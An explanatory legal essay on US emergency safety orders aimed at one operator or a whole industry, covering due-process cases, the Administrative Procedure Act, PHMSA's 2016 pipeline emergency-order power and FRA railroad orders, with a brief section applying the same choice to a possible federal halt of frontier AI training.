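# Emergency safety orders against one operator or a whole industry: US transport law and the question of an AI halt

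## What an emergency safety order is, and why it matters whom it names

An emergency safety order is a command from a government agency that binds people before they have had a hearing. In the United States, the regulators of pipelines, railroads, hazardous cargo and aircraft can all issue some form of emergency order when people could die before an ordinary proceeding finishes. Some orders apply to one company. For example, the Federal Railroad Administration can order a railroad to stop running trains over a bad stretch of its own track, without restricting other railroads. Others apply to everyone with the same equipment. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, the order covered every US airline that flew the type, regardless of the airline's own record.

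Whether an order names one company or a whole class affects which law applies. If an agency shuts down one company because of facts about that company, the company has a right to be heard, and the dispute is mostly about when the hearing must take place. If the agency binds a whole class, individual members may have no constitutional right to a hearing, but the agency has to deal with the statute on how federal agencies make rules. Bills now before Congress would let federal officials halt work on the most advanced artificial intelligence, and anyone drafting such a power has to decide whom a halt should name.

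### When the hearing can come afterwards

Under the Fifth Amendment, the federal government may not deprive anyone of property without due process of law, which ordinarily means holding a hearing first. The usual test for how much process is due, and when, comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about a man whose Social Security disability payments the government had stopped without an evidentiary hearing. The justices decided that a hearing after the cut-off was enough. They weighed the private interest against the government's interest, including the burden of extra procedure, and considered how likely the existing procedure was to produce mistakes and how much additional safeguards would help. The government's case was stronger because the loss could be repaired. A recipient who won the later hearing got full retroactive relief, according to the Encyclopedia.com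 entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*.

A closed mine or a grounded airline is harder to compensate, because winning later does not bring back the lost weeks of work. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this problem in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). Under a federal strip-mining law, the Secretary of the Interior had to order a mine to stop all or part of its work as soon as a federal inspection led him to find a violation that put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant and imminent environmental harm. The mine operator got no hearing beforehand, but it could immediately ask for temporary relief, and the Secretary had five days to answer. The order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine. The operator could also demand a full administrative hearing and then go to court.

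A federal district judge in Virginia had found this unconstitutional. Inspectors had issued three closure orders against one company, which lost a good deal of money before all three failed on appeal. The judge concluded that the inspectors were applying subjective criteria. He also thought five days was too long for a shut mine to wait and substituted 24 hours.

The Supreme Court reversed him on both points. Congress had written the closure power with the Buffalo Creek flood in mind. In that 1972 disaster, a coal-waste dam collapsed in West Virginia, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. The justices placed such orders in a line of permissible emergency measures going back to 1908. They also found the legal standard specific enough. A danger was imminent if one could reasonably expect substantial physical harm before the operator could fix the problem. For death or serious injury,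 the test was whether a rational person would expose himself to the danger in the meantime. The Court thought this was tighter than several standards that had already survived challenge, including one for emergencies in air safety. It took the three failed orders as evidence that the appeals process worked.

*Hodel* gives emergency regulators considerable discretion, with some limits. The Court judged the statute as written and did not consider whether any particular closure was justified. In a footnote, it left open how it would rule on an agency with a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action, but said that three reversals fell far short of showing such a pattern. It also relied on an older statement that a later hearing suffices "where only property rights are concerned". A company that could show that an order burdened, for example, its speech as well as its business would have an argument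 that the mine operators lacked.

### Who has a right to a hearing at all

*Mathews* and *Hodel* both assumed that the person affected should have a hearing at some stage. Two older cases about Denver property taxes show when that assumption holds.

The first, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), concerned the bill for paving a street. A city board divided the cost among the lots that were supposed to benefit. The city then invited the owners to file written complaints within thirty days and promised to hear them. The owners filed many, including that some lots gained nothing from the paving, that the district's boundaries were arbitrary, and that the contractor had not finished the job. The city council met in a special session without telling the owners, recorded that nobody had objected to how the board had divided the cost, and confirmed the tax. The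 Court held the tax void because the chance to file written objections was not enough. Owners were entitled to support their objections with argument, "however brief", and if necessary with proof, however informal.

Seven years later, another Denver property owner relied on that decision to challenge a much larger measure. State boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40 percent, and the owner complained that it had been given no chance to be heard. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the owner in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner*, wrote that when a rule covers more than a few people, it is impracticable to give each of them a direct voice. Legislatures pass statutes that can ruin people without hearing them individually, he wrote, and those people are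 protected by their power, immediate or remote, over whoever makes the rule. Holmes conceded that the increase could be unjust to an owner whose property had already been assessed at full value, but he found that this did not create a right to a hearing on the general increase.

Holmes did not overrule the paving case but described it as one about a small number of people who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds". This description contains two tests: how many people the measure affects, and whether the government acted on facts particular to each of them. Both gave the same result in Denver, but a measure can rest on an entirely general ground and still affect only three companies, because only those three do what it regulates. Holmes's political argument is weakest there, as three companies cannot outvote anyone. But the other half of his reasoning still applies,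 since a hearing on one company's circumstances adds little when the decision did not depend on them.

### Orders and rules under the Administrative Procedure Act

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies must act, centres on a similar division. The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a "rule" as an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, and an "order" as the agency's final disposition of any other matter. The process that leads to an order is called "adjudication". It includes licensing, so an agency that suspends one operator's certificate is adjudicating.

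The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, says in its guide *Administrative Procedure Act* that rulemaking is essentially legislative and looks ahead, while adjudication settles past and present rights and liabilities. Emergency safety orders can have features of both. An order to stop using a piece of track, for example, is based on the track's present condition but controls what the railroad may do in the future. Under the Act, a rule may also be of "general or particular applicability". ACUS thinks the drafters probably added "or particular" to cover such things as setting rates. A measure that names a single company is therefore not automatically an "order" in the Act's sense. An agency can also title a document "emergency order" even if it binds an entire industry and works like a rule.

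The classification matters because the procedures differ greatly. The Act prescribes almost no procedures for most adjudication, so a company's protections come from the Constitution and the particular safety statute. The agency must hold something like a trial, usually before an administrative law judge, only when a statute calls for a decision on the record after a hearing.

A rule normally has to go through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and considers written comments from anyone interested. It then publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. This statutory requirement goes beyond the constitutional minimum. After *Bi-Metallic*, members of a large class have no constitutional claim to individual hearings, but the Act still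 entitles them to comment.

An agency facing an imminent danger cannot wait for comments, and the Act lets it skip notice and comment if it finds, for "good cause", that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must print that finding and brief reasons with the rule. Agencies do this often. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 116 major "interim final rules" from January 2013 to January 2025. These are rules with large economic effects that agencies issue first and open to comment afterwards. GAO found that agencies had cited good cause for 82 of them (*Federal Rulemaking*, 2026).

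Agencies use the good cause exception often, but courts read it narrowly and want evidence of a specific harm that waiting would cause, as the Congressional Research Service found in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). An agency cannot rely only on the safety purpose of its statute or on speculation that the record doesn't support. In 1989 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against the FAA over emergency rules that the agency had taken two years to issue. In 1995 the same court let the FAA impose safety rules on helicopter operators without notice and comment after seven fatal accidents in nine months.

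An agency's delay counts as evidence against its claim of an emergency. Courts have rejected good-cause claims after waits of six to eight months, although the Supreme Court accepted two months of drafting for a COVID-19 rule in 2022. The government was acting against an expected surge in infections in that case, so an agency need not wait for harm to occur if the record supports its forecast. Courts have also excused agencies from giving advance notice when the notice would cause the harm. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, for example, sellers who heard of a coming price freeze would have rushed to raise prices. But when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission argued in 1992 that developers would rush damaging projects through before stricter permit rules took effect, it lost because it had no evidence that they would or could.

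If a court rejects an agency's claim of good cause, it may strike down the rule, though the Congressional Research Service notes that this is less likely if the agency took comments after issuing the rule and answered them in a final version. Congress can also remove the need to argue good cause by writing a separate emergency procedure into a statute, which courts may treat as displacing the general one.

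### Three kinds of emergency order

Emergency orders come in three kinds, depending on whom they bind. No general statute sets out these categories, but an agency must make a different finding for each.

A single-operator order names one company or facility and rests on facts about it. The transport statutes usually require an imminent hazard, meaning that serious harm is substantially likely before an ordinary proceeding could finish. The agency has to find that hazard in the company's own track, pipe or business practices, much as the federal inspectors in *Hodel* had to find it at a particular mine. The company can contest every part of the finding, and a prompt hearing is useful because the company knows the facts better than anyone else.

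A shared-feature order binds everyone who has the same design, part, cargo, location or practice. The agency has to find that the feature is dangerous, and the hard part is usually inferring from past accidents that equipment that has not failed yet is also dangerous. Two crashes of one aircraft type are a reason to ground the rest of the fleet if the cause lies in the design, but a much weaker reason if it lies in one airline's maintenance. Excellent maintenance does not exempt an airline from the order, but the airline can argue that its own aircraft lack the feature or that the agency has misjudged the cause.

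An industry-wide order binds every company in a regulated industry, and it needs the broadest finding, one about a condition or practice across the whole industry. A single accident will seldom support such a finding. The agency should expect to explain why it did not limit the order to the company that had the accident, or to the companies that share its equipment. This kind of order can overlap with the previous one. If every pipeline company used the same valve, an order about the valve would be both.

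If an agency names only one company when the fault is in a part that other companies also use, the danger remains at those companies, and people may suspect the agency chose its target for other reasons. An order covering the whole industry also stops companies that were operating safely, so a mistaken order does more harm.

### The same choice for an AI halt

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. It produces a model in a training run, a very large computation, often lasting months, in which specialised chips process data and adjust the numbers that determine how the model responds. To single out the biggest runs, lawmakers often use a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, commonly 10^26.

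A halt could follow either of the transport patterns. If the danger lies with one developer, because its model has behaved alarmingly in tests or its security is poor, the natural response is an order against that developer alone. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, appears to allow such an order. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

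The danger might instead come from training at that scale, whoever does it. A halt for every developer above a compute threshold would be a shared-feature order, with the amount of computation as the shared feature in place of the aircraft type, and the government would need evidence that this amount is what makes a run dangerous. Such a halt would also raise the difficulty that *Bi-Metallic* left open. That case concerned a tax on property owners across Denver, but far fewer companies can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, so a halt written in general terms could still fall on a group small enough for each member to argue that the government had it in mind.

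## Pipelines: the industry-wide power Congress added in 2016

Until 2016, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the US Department of Transportation's pipeline regulator, could shut down a dangerous pipeline immediately, but it had to deal with operators one at a time. If thirty companies had laid the same defective pipe, PHMSA could make a separate case against each of them or send them all advice. In June 2016, Congress let it issue one emergency order to many operators. PHMSA does not appear to have used the power since.

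### Orders against one operator

PHMSA's older tool is the corrective action order, which Congress authorised in section 60112 of title 49 of the U.S. Code. According to PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2019), the final rule on the newer power, the agency can issue one when it finds that a particular pipeline facility "is or would be hazardous to life, property, or the environment". It must first consider, where relevant, characteristics of the pipe such as its age, manufacturer and resistance to corrosion, what the pipe carries and at what pressure, and the soil, climate and population along the route. It must also consider any recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. PHMSA can then order the operator to restrict or suspend use of the facility, or to inspect, test, repair or replace it.

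PHMSA normally gives an operator notice and the chance of a hearing before issuing an order. It can skip both if it finds that waiting would likely cause serious harm, but it must then offer a hearing and an expedited review as soon as practicable. An order issued this way applies to a single operator, much like the mine closures in *Hodel*.

PHMSA can issue a safety order for a condition that poses a "pipeline integrity risk" but no imminent danger. It must first give the operator notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The U.S. Code requires the agency to consider whether the condition is likely to get worse and whether it exists or could develop on other parts of the pipeline. The agency doesn't have to consider whether other pipelines have the same flaw.

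After a pipeline failure near Willow River, Minnesota, on 16 January 2026, PHMSA issued a corrective action order to the operator, Northern Natural Gas Company. Because the order addressed one failure and one operator, PHMSA did not have to show that anyone else's pipelines were dangerous, but it also could not use the order to require anything of other companies.

PHMSA's action against another company, Energy Transfer, shows that action against one operator can extend beyond the part that failed. In early 2025, the company's Twin Oaks pipeline leaked in Pennsylvania and contaminated drinking-water wells. The line dates from 1958 and carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel 105.5 miles to Newark, New Jersey. The leak involved a repair sleeve, a steel shell that crews fit around a damaged section of pipe. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that PHMSA let the line keep running at 20 percent lower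 pressure and gave the company 90 days to submit a plan for replacing sleeves whose integrity it could not reasonably assure. The agency's notice referred to a "pipeline integrity risk", the statutory ground for a safety order.

In September 2026, another Energy Transfer pipeline spilled oil just north of Detroit. *Federal Regulators Raise Broader Pipeline Safety Concerns* (Siditsky, 2026) reports that PHMSA issued an order on 21 September identifying similarities between the sleeve failures on the two lines and raising the concern that the company might have comparable problems elsewhere in its network. By October, a federal probe of the company's pipelines was under way (Lavelle, 2026, *Michigan Spill Prompts Federal Probe of Energy Transfer Pipelines' Safety*). PHMSA could thus use two failures as grounds for concern about the company's other lines, but it would need a different power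 to bind other companies that use similar sleeves.

In its interim rule of October 2016, *Pipeline Safety*, PHMSA took the position that the law did not allow a corrective action order against more than one owner or operator. In 2019 it wrote only that it had "historically" used such orders against a single owner, operator or facility. The change probably makes little practical difference, because the agency still has to find that a particular facility is hazardous. A concern about one brand of pipe used by thirty companies would still require thirty findings. The quick alternative was an advisory bulletin, which reaches the whole industry but contains only recommendations.

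### What section 16 requires

PHMSA asked Congress to fill this gap. In May 2016, while the request was pending, the Congressional Research Service (2016) described it as a power to address urgent "industry-wide safety conditions" without prior notice. Lawmakers were also reacting to a leak at a natural gas storage site that had released 5.4 billion cubic feet of gas and temporarily displaced more than 2,000 households and two schools.

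Congress created the new power in section 16 of the Protecting our Infrastructure of Pipelines and Enhancing Safety Act of 2016 (the PIPES Act), which the President signed on 22 June 2016. Documents from that period cite it as 49 U.S.C. 60117(o), but it is now subsection (p) because amendments in 2020 inserted new material earlier in the section. The same amendments moved safety orders from (l) to (m), so the reference to (l) in PHMSA's 2019 regulations now points to the wrong provision. As of 6 June 2026, section 60117 had last been amended in December 2020, and no reauthorisation of the pipeline laws had changed the power.

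Before issuing an order, PHMSA must determine that an unsafe condition or practice, or a combination of them, "constitutes or is causing an imminent hazard". Congress defined an imminent hazard in the usual way, as one where serious harm is substantially likely before a formal proceeding could finish. The harm can be death, serious illness, severe injury, or substantial endangerment of health, property or the environment.

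The definition measures urgency against the length of the ordinary process, not a fixed number of days, so a slower process allows a more distant harm to count as imminent. PHMSA's interim regulations specified a formal "administrative" proceeding for this comparison. The American Gas Association, a trade group, objected that Congress had not used the word "administrative", and PHMSA deleted it, explaining that the proceeding could take any form. The objection may have widened PHMSA's power, since the agency can now argue for a comparison with a proceeding slower than its own hearings.

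PHMSA then has to consider, "as appropriate", how the order itself would affect public health and safety, the national or regional economy or national security, and operators' ability to keep serving customers. The factors listed for a corrective action order concern how dangerous the facility is, and none covers the effects of closing it. Congress had reason to treat the two differently, because customers may be able to get by without one closed line, but an order that closes many lines in winter could leave homes without heat.

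Section 16 also requires PHMSA to consult federal and state agencies and people who know pipelines, "as the Secretary determines appropriate". INGAA, the trade group for operators of long-distance gas pipelines, had 24 members with about 200,000 miles of pipeline. In *Comments of the Interstate Natural Gas Association of America* (2016), it took this to mean that PHMSA could choose whom to consult but had to consult someone. It wanted PHMSA always to ask the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission before binding any pipeline that the commission regulates, and it offered its own technical help. PHMSA answered that Congress had let it decide when consultation was appropriate, taking into account the urgency of the situation, and refused to commit to a fixed list.

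PHMSA may impose restrictions "only to the extent necessary to abate the imminent hazard". It must state in writing what the hazard is, whom the order binds, what they must do or stop doing, how they can obtain relief, and how it weighed the order's wider effects. It must also explain how it tailored the order to the hazard and why corrective action orders and safety orders would not be enough.

This last explanation makes the new power a fallback. Nothing in section 16 expressly prevents PHMSA from using it against one company, but the agency would have trouble explaining why its usual tool for a single operator was insufficient. The new power is easier to justify when many companies share the danger, because PHMSA could say that making separate findings for each facility would take too long.

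PHMSA has given three examples of when it might issue an emergency order:

- a natural disaster affects many pipelines in one region;
- someone discovers a serious flaw in pipe, manufactured equipment or a supplier's materials;
- an accident shows that a particular practice in the industry is dangerous, and operators have to change it at once or for the time being.

All three would normally lead to shared-feature orders, with a location, a part or a practice as the feature. Only an order based on a practice could easily become industry-wide, if every operator followed that practice. It also depends on the hardest inference, because an accident at one company is much weaker evidence about how the others work than a map showing which pipelines cross a flooded area, or purchase records that may show who bought a bad batch of pipe.

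### How PHMSA wrote the regulations

Congress gave PHMSA 60 days to issue temporary regulations and 270 days to issue final ones. The agency published the temporary regulations on 14 October 2016, almost eight weeks late, and the final ones on 1 October 2019, about two and a half years late.

PHMSA issued the interim rule without notice and comment, claiming good cause. It argued that the standard 60-day comment period would have used up all the time Congress allowed and that section 16 already dictated much of the content. INGAA generally supported the rule but cited court decisions holding that neither a statutory deadline nor a rule's temporary nature is good cause in itself. PHMSA's argument was also harder to defend because the deadline had already passed when the rule came out. The agency took comments for 60 days afterwards and changed the rule substantially in response, which would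 have helped its case if anyone had sued.

It received eight comments. Five came from trade associations, including a joint one from the American Petroleum Institute and the Association of Oil Pipe Lines. Two came from pipeline companies and one from an individual. Most supported the rule overall, and the industry mainly asked for stronger procedural protections.

One of these requests concerned the interim rule's basis for an order, which had allowed PHMSA to act when a violation of the safety laws created an imminent hazard. Trade groups argued that a violation was not enough by itself, and the petroleum and oil-pipeline groups added that an operator should have a hearing before the agency found a violation. PHMSA removed the word "violation" from the standard for issuing an order. It can still describe possible violations among the facts behind an order, but it must bring a separate proceeding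 to establish that a company broke the law. This suits an order covering many companies, because some of them may have the dangerous condition without having broken any rule.

### Telling many operators that an order binds them

Under the interim rule, PHMSA would have announced emergency orders in the Federal Register and on its website, without its usual personal service. INGAA warned that an operator might not realise an order applied to it if the order did not name it. It cited the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* for the principle that publication is not sufficient notice when the sender can easily get the affected parties' contact details. PHMSA had those details for every operator it regulated.

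PHMSA accepted the argument. It must now serve an order on every operator it "reasonably expects to be affected", by certified mail, courier or an electronic method that confirms receipt, and it must also publish the order. The agency did not think this would be difficult, since operators file annual reports and its contact database stays current. An operator that PHMSA fails to identify would still have to rely on the published notice.

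An operator that has been served with an order may still be unable to tell whether it has the dangerous feature. INGAA argued that this could happen with a flaw in pipe or equipment even when the order is very specific. It wanted PHMSA to be able to give operators a set period to investigate before they had to take a line out of service or replace equipment. The final regulations contain no such grace period, so whether an operator gets time to investigate would depend on the particular order.

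When one company's accident prompts an industry-wide order, other operators that follow the same practice will know little about the cause. If the NTSB is investigating, the company that had the accident typically agrees not to discuss the cause publicly. The other operators would then have to dispute PHMSA's reasoning without seeing much of the evidence for it.

PHMSA dealt with part of this problem by letting operators amend their petitions for review when new information emerged. It also dropped a provision of the interim rule that let it refuse a formal hearing when a petition identified no disputed facts. American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), which represents refiners, had argued that operators without access to the facts needed a hearing to obtain them. An operator can now insist on a trial-type hearing before an administrative law judge, who can issue subpoenas and order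 depositions.

Operators facing a corrective action order have no right to demand a formal hearing. According to PHMSA, section 16 is the only provision under which Congress has let a company demand one in a PHMSA enforcement action. The agency supposed that Congress allowed it there because an emergency order could have much broader effects than an order against one operator. Congress thus gave the more formal hearing to members of the larger group, whereas in *Londoner* and *Bi-Metallic* the few people singled out had the stronger claim to be heard. Chaparral Energy, a pipeline operator, asked PHMSA to extend that right to corrective action orders, but the agency declined, calling the request beyond the scope of the rulemaking.

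### Combining petitions and releasing individual operators

PHMSA must decide a petition for review within 30 days, under a procedure it modelled largely on its rules for hazardous cargo. If it misses that deadline, the order lapses unless the agency finds in writing that the imminent hazard still exists. The operator can then go to a federal district court, but the order stays in force during the case.

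Thirty days is a short time to decide dozens of petitions, and PHMSA insisted on being able to combine those with common issues of law or fact. AFPM objected that each operator had its own right to petition and should have to consent before its petition was combined with others. The petroleum and oil-pipeline groups made a narrower objection, that PHMSA should not combine petitions seeking a formal hearing with those seeking a cheaper decision on paper.

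PHMSA rejected both objections. It reasoned that a company could leave the hearing to others and still have the agency consider its petition in full. But it agreed, at INGAA's suggestion, to let combined petitions be separated if circumstances changed.

PHMSA explained that the 30 days in a combined case run from the first petition. If another operator files on day 20 and PHMSA adds that petition to the case, ten days remain to deal with any facts specific to that operator. Under the U.S. Code, a missed deadline ends "the order", and no wording limits this to the company that petitioned. Read literally, this means a missed deadline on one operator's petition could end the order for every operator, unless PHMSA made its written finding in time.

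An operator can also ask to be released from the order while others remain bound. INGAA pointed out that one company might have a few short segments to repair while another had hundreds of miles, and thought it unfair to make the first wait for the second. The American Gas Association made a similar request. PHMSA confirmed that it could end an order for one operator or a group of operators once the hazard had abated for them, and that it could also grant partial relief. It promised to include a procedure for such requests in each order.

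This possibility of release is important to making a shared-feature order fair, because PHMSA can bind a whole group without studying each member. A company whose circumstances differ can present its own facts afterwards. The burden of proof also helps, since PHMSA must show in a review proceeding that the order is valid by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. But the company has to start the process itself, and it still carries the cost of complying until it wins. If nobody petitions, the order continues until PHMSA finds in writing that the hazard has ended or a court terminates the order.

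### Why an order may not replace a rule

An order that binds a whole industry for years would amount to a regulation without notice and comment. Congress anticipated this in section 16, under which an emergency order may not change PHMSA's obligations under the rulemaking provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act or give the agency authority to amend the Code of Federal Regulations.

INGAA wanted PHMSA to copy these limits into its own regulations. The agency considered that unnecessary because the statute already applied, but it added a safeguard that no commenter had requested. After an order has been in force for more than 365 days, PHMSA must assess whether the imminent hazard still exists. PHMSA must rescind the order if the hazard has ended; otherwise it must begin a rulemaking as soon as practicable, publishing a proposal and taking public comment on whether to make the emergency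 measures permanent.

The law firm Bracewell read this more strictly, telling clients in *PHMSA Updates its Latest Enforcement Tool* that the agency would have to withdraw a year-old order as well as begin a rulemaking. But the regulation requires PHMSA to rescind the order only if the hazard has ended, and there is no deadline for completing the new rule. PHMSA took almost three years to finalize a set of interim procedural regulations, so an emergency order could stay in force for a long time while the agency wrote the new rule. An operator could still argue in court that PHMSA was using the order to avoid rulemaking, and the limits in section 16 would support that argument.

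### No known pipeline emergency order

When the first regulations came out in 2016, Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx said of the new power in a U.S. Department of Transportation announcement, "We hope we never have to use it". Some industry lawyers expected that the agency would use it. James Curry, a former PHMSA attorney then in private practice, told Pipeline & Gas Journal (2016) that the agency might issue emergency orders where it had previously issued non-binding advisory bulletins.

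PHMSA seems not to have used the power so far, as Foxx had hoped. Bracewell reported in October 2019 that the agency had not used it since issuing the interim rule three years earlier. Web searches up to 6 December 2026 found no later order on pipelines. The searches were not exhaustive, but PHMSA has to publish these orders in the Federal Register and on its website, so one would be hard to miss. The power remains available. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained the definition of a pipeline emergency order in August 2026.

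Operators have had no section 16 order to challenge in court. Nobody knows how a judge would apply the imminent-hazard definition to a danger spread over many companies, or how fully PHMSA would have to explain why it did not use its single-operator tools. Congress could copy the wording for another industry, but no agency is known to have tried the procedure on a pipeline.

PHMSA's response to problems with repair sleeves may help explain why it has held back. On 28 January 2026, the agency published an advisory notice to operators of hazardous-liquid pipelines about Type A sleeves, one common design. These can fail if crews install them badly, according to PolicyRisk's *PHMSA Warns of Risks in Pipeline Repair Sleeves* (2026). PHMSA cited incidents in South Carolina in 2014, North Carolina in 2020 and Pennsylvania in 2025. The problem is close to the agency's own example of a serious equipment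 flaw, yet PHMSA chose an advisory notice, the tool Curry had expected emergency orders to replace.

The choice is defensible on those facts. Three incidents in just over ten years show that the sleeves can fail, but they are weak evidence that another serious failure was substantially likely before an ordinary proceeding could finish. If poor installation is the cause, the risk also depends on each operator's workmanship, so an operator's use of the sleeves is a poor guide to whether its pipelines are dangerous. PHMSA would have had to justify an order covering companies with sound sleeves as well as those with bad ones. The Michigan spill in September strengthened the case for urgency, but this second failure was at the same company, Energy Transfer, and PHMSA's order of 21 September dealt with that company's network.

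## Railroads: one statute used against one railroad and against all

Congress gave the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) its emergency power in 1970, 46 years before it let PHMSA bind many pipeline operators with one order. Congress has never specified how many railroads an FRA order may cover. The FRA has used the power to close a single bridge in Oregon and to change how 100,000 employees of 685 railroads worked with track switches.

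### What section 20104 allows

Section 20104 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Emergency authority*, gives the power to the Secretary of Transportation, who has delegated it to FRA's Administrator. FRA must first decide, through testing, inspection, investigation or research, that an unsafe condition or practice, or a combination of them, has created "an emergency situation" in which people could die or get hurt, or the environment could suffer significant harm. Congress added the environmental ground in 2008. FRA can then immediately order whatever "restrictions and prohibitions" may be necessary to abate the situation, without the hearing that a neighbouring section requires for ordinary rules and orders.

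Section 20104 gives FRA more freedom than PHMSA has over pipelines. It doesn't define an emergency situation, so FRA doesn't have to meet PHMSA's imminent-hazard test. FRA also doesn't have to consult anyone, consider the effect on the economy or on customers, or explain why a milder measure would fail. It must describe the dangerous condition or practice and explain how to obtain relief from the order, which it can keep in force for as long as the emergency exists.

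The part of the section that authorises orders refers only to conditions and practices, not to a railroad, owner or operator, so an order can reach as far as FRA finds the danger extends. It can cover a single rotten bridge, or every railroad if crews everywhere share a dangerous habit.

After issuing an order, FRA must offer a review under the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that governs trial-type adjudication. Congress chose this procedure for all emergency orders, including those that bind the whole industry and look much more like rules. If someone petitions and FRA has not finished the review within 30 days, the order lapses unless FRA decides in writing that the emergency still exists. The 30 days run from the date of the order, so a railroad that petitions on day 25 leaves FRA five days. PHMSA's 30 days run from the petition. Because FRA can extend its order without finishing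 the review, the deadline does more to make the agency reconsider the emergency than to guarantee the railroad an answer.

Congress also let railroad employees go to court to demand an order. This is unusual because courts ordinarily let an agency decide whether to act against a company. An employee, or the employee's authorised representative, can sue if FRA's failure to issue an order, "without any reasonable basis", may expose the employee to imminent physical injury at work. They can sue where the alleged emergency is, where the railroad has its main office, or in Washington, D.C. The judge applies the ordinary standards for reviewing agency action, so FRA should win if it had a reasonable basis for not issuing an order. The section gives no such right to passengers or people living beside the tracks.

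The orders on a Federal Railroad Administration list covering 1998 to 2008 varied widely in scope. Orders No. 22 and No. 25 each stopped trains on one bridge. No. 23 prohibited the use of tank cars whose truck bolsters, the beams that rest a car's weight on its wheel assemblies, had particular identification and pattern numbers. This was a very clear example of a shared-feature order, because the numbers on the part determined whether a car was covered. Between them, the other three orders on the list stopped one railroad and changed working practices on all railroads.

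### Shutting down one railroad

FRA shut down the Northwestern Pacific Railroad in November 1998, after more than eight years of dealing with the line's poor condition. The railroad carried mostly timber and some hazardous cargo through northern California. In 1990, when the line had a different name, FRA issued an emergency order that barred passengers and restricted hazardous cargo on part of it. In June 1997, the railroad signed an agreement with FRA and California's utilities regulator to make repairs and train its staff by set dates. A year later, it had completed three of the eleven items. FRA then turned most of the agreement into a binding compliance order, but the railroad disobeyed much of that too, and abandoned a 24-class course for track inspectors after two classes.

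The *Emergency Order to Prevent Operation of Trains on Northwestern Pacific Railroad's trackage* describes what FRA inspectors found that autumn. On the southern part of the line, they recorded 298 defects in 148 miles of track, 254 of them in the crossties. Broken or split ties can let the rails spread until wheels drop off them. The signals did not work at 32 of the railroad's 127 signalled road crossings. Some of these crossings were in towns, including one in Petaluma that 22,000 vehicles used every day. The railroad had told its crews to stop at such crossings and direct traffic by hand, but inspectors learned of a crew that had not.

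FRA concluded that continued use of the line was an imminent threat to the public and that, given the railroad's record, relying on its cooperation would not adequately protect the public. The order stopped all trains from 27 November, except work trains making repairs at up to 10 miles per hour (mph). To reopen fully, the railroad had to meet ten conditions. It had to repair and test every crossing signal, bring the track up to the lowest class in FRA's standards, clear vegetation, write a 12-month maintenance plan, and train and certify its inspectors. FRA promised to inspect the line within 30 days of hearing that the work was done and to answer within another seven. The railroad could also reopen one stretch at a time after meeting the requirements that applied to the whole system.

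FRA moved much faster against the Blackwell Northern Gateway Railroad, which ran about 37 miles between Blackwell, Oklahoma, and Wellington, Kansas. New owners took over around 1 October 2023. FRA began investigating after a derailment on 27 December and issued Emergency Order No. 33 on 2 February 2024. Justin Franz emphasised in *FRA Issues Rare Emergency Order Shutting Down Oklahoma Short Line* how seldom the agency issues such orders.

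The investigation found two derailments the railroad had not reported. In both, the person driving the train was not a qualified engineer. In at least one, the locomotive was several years overdue for inspection. The railroad had no track inspection records from its first three months under the new owners. FRA also had evidence that a co-owner had driven trains without training, given the agency false information and told employees to prepare false records of their working hours.

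In mid-January, the railroad's manager told FRA that all its track would go out of service. But on 28 January, witnesses reported that a maintenance vehicle on the rails had nearly hit a car at a road crossing. The crossing signals were not on, and nobody was directing traffic. FRA issued the order five days later. It was stricter than the California order, prohibiting trains, locomotives and any other equipment on the rails "under any circumstances", with no exception for repair trains.

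Blackwell Northern had to meet 14 conditions before it could run again. These included submitting programs for certifying engineers and conductors, inspecting all its track jointly with FRA and fixing the defects, auditing its records of working hours, and certifying that its locomotives were fit for service. Every railroad already had to do nearly all of this under federal rules. A company in this position can dispute the inspectors' facts, but it will struggle to argue that the conditions for reopening are unreasonable.

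### Why the switch order covered every railroad

An industry-wide order also binds railroads that have had no accidents, and FRA justified this in detail in 2005. The danger came from switches, the movable sections of track that send a train onto one line or another. On lines without signals, a crew that forgets to reset a hand-operated switch can send the next train into a siding with no warning. According to *Emergency Order Requiring Special Handling, Instruction and Testing of Railroad Operating Rules* (Federal Register, 2005), railroads reported no more than three accidents of this kind a year from 2000 to 2003, but eight in 2004. On 6 January 2005, a misaligned switch in Graniteville, South Carolina, sent a freight train into a standing train, rupturing a tank car of chlorine. Nine people died, and 5,400 residents had to leave their homes.

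Four days after Graniteville, FRA issued a non-binding safety advisory and began work on a rule. The accidents then almost stopped for nearly six months. But five more happened between July and September, and the last three, all within 28 days, killed one railroad employee and injured eight. The advisory committee working on the rule was not due to report until February 2006. FRA decided that a second advisory might bring only another pause, so on 19 October it issued Order No. 24 to apply until it could finish the rule.

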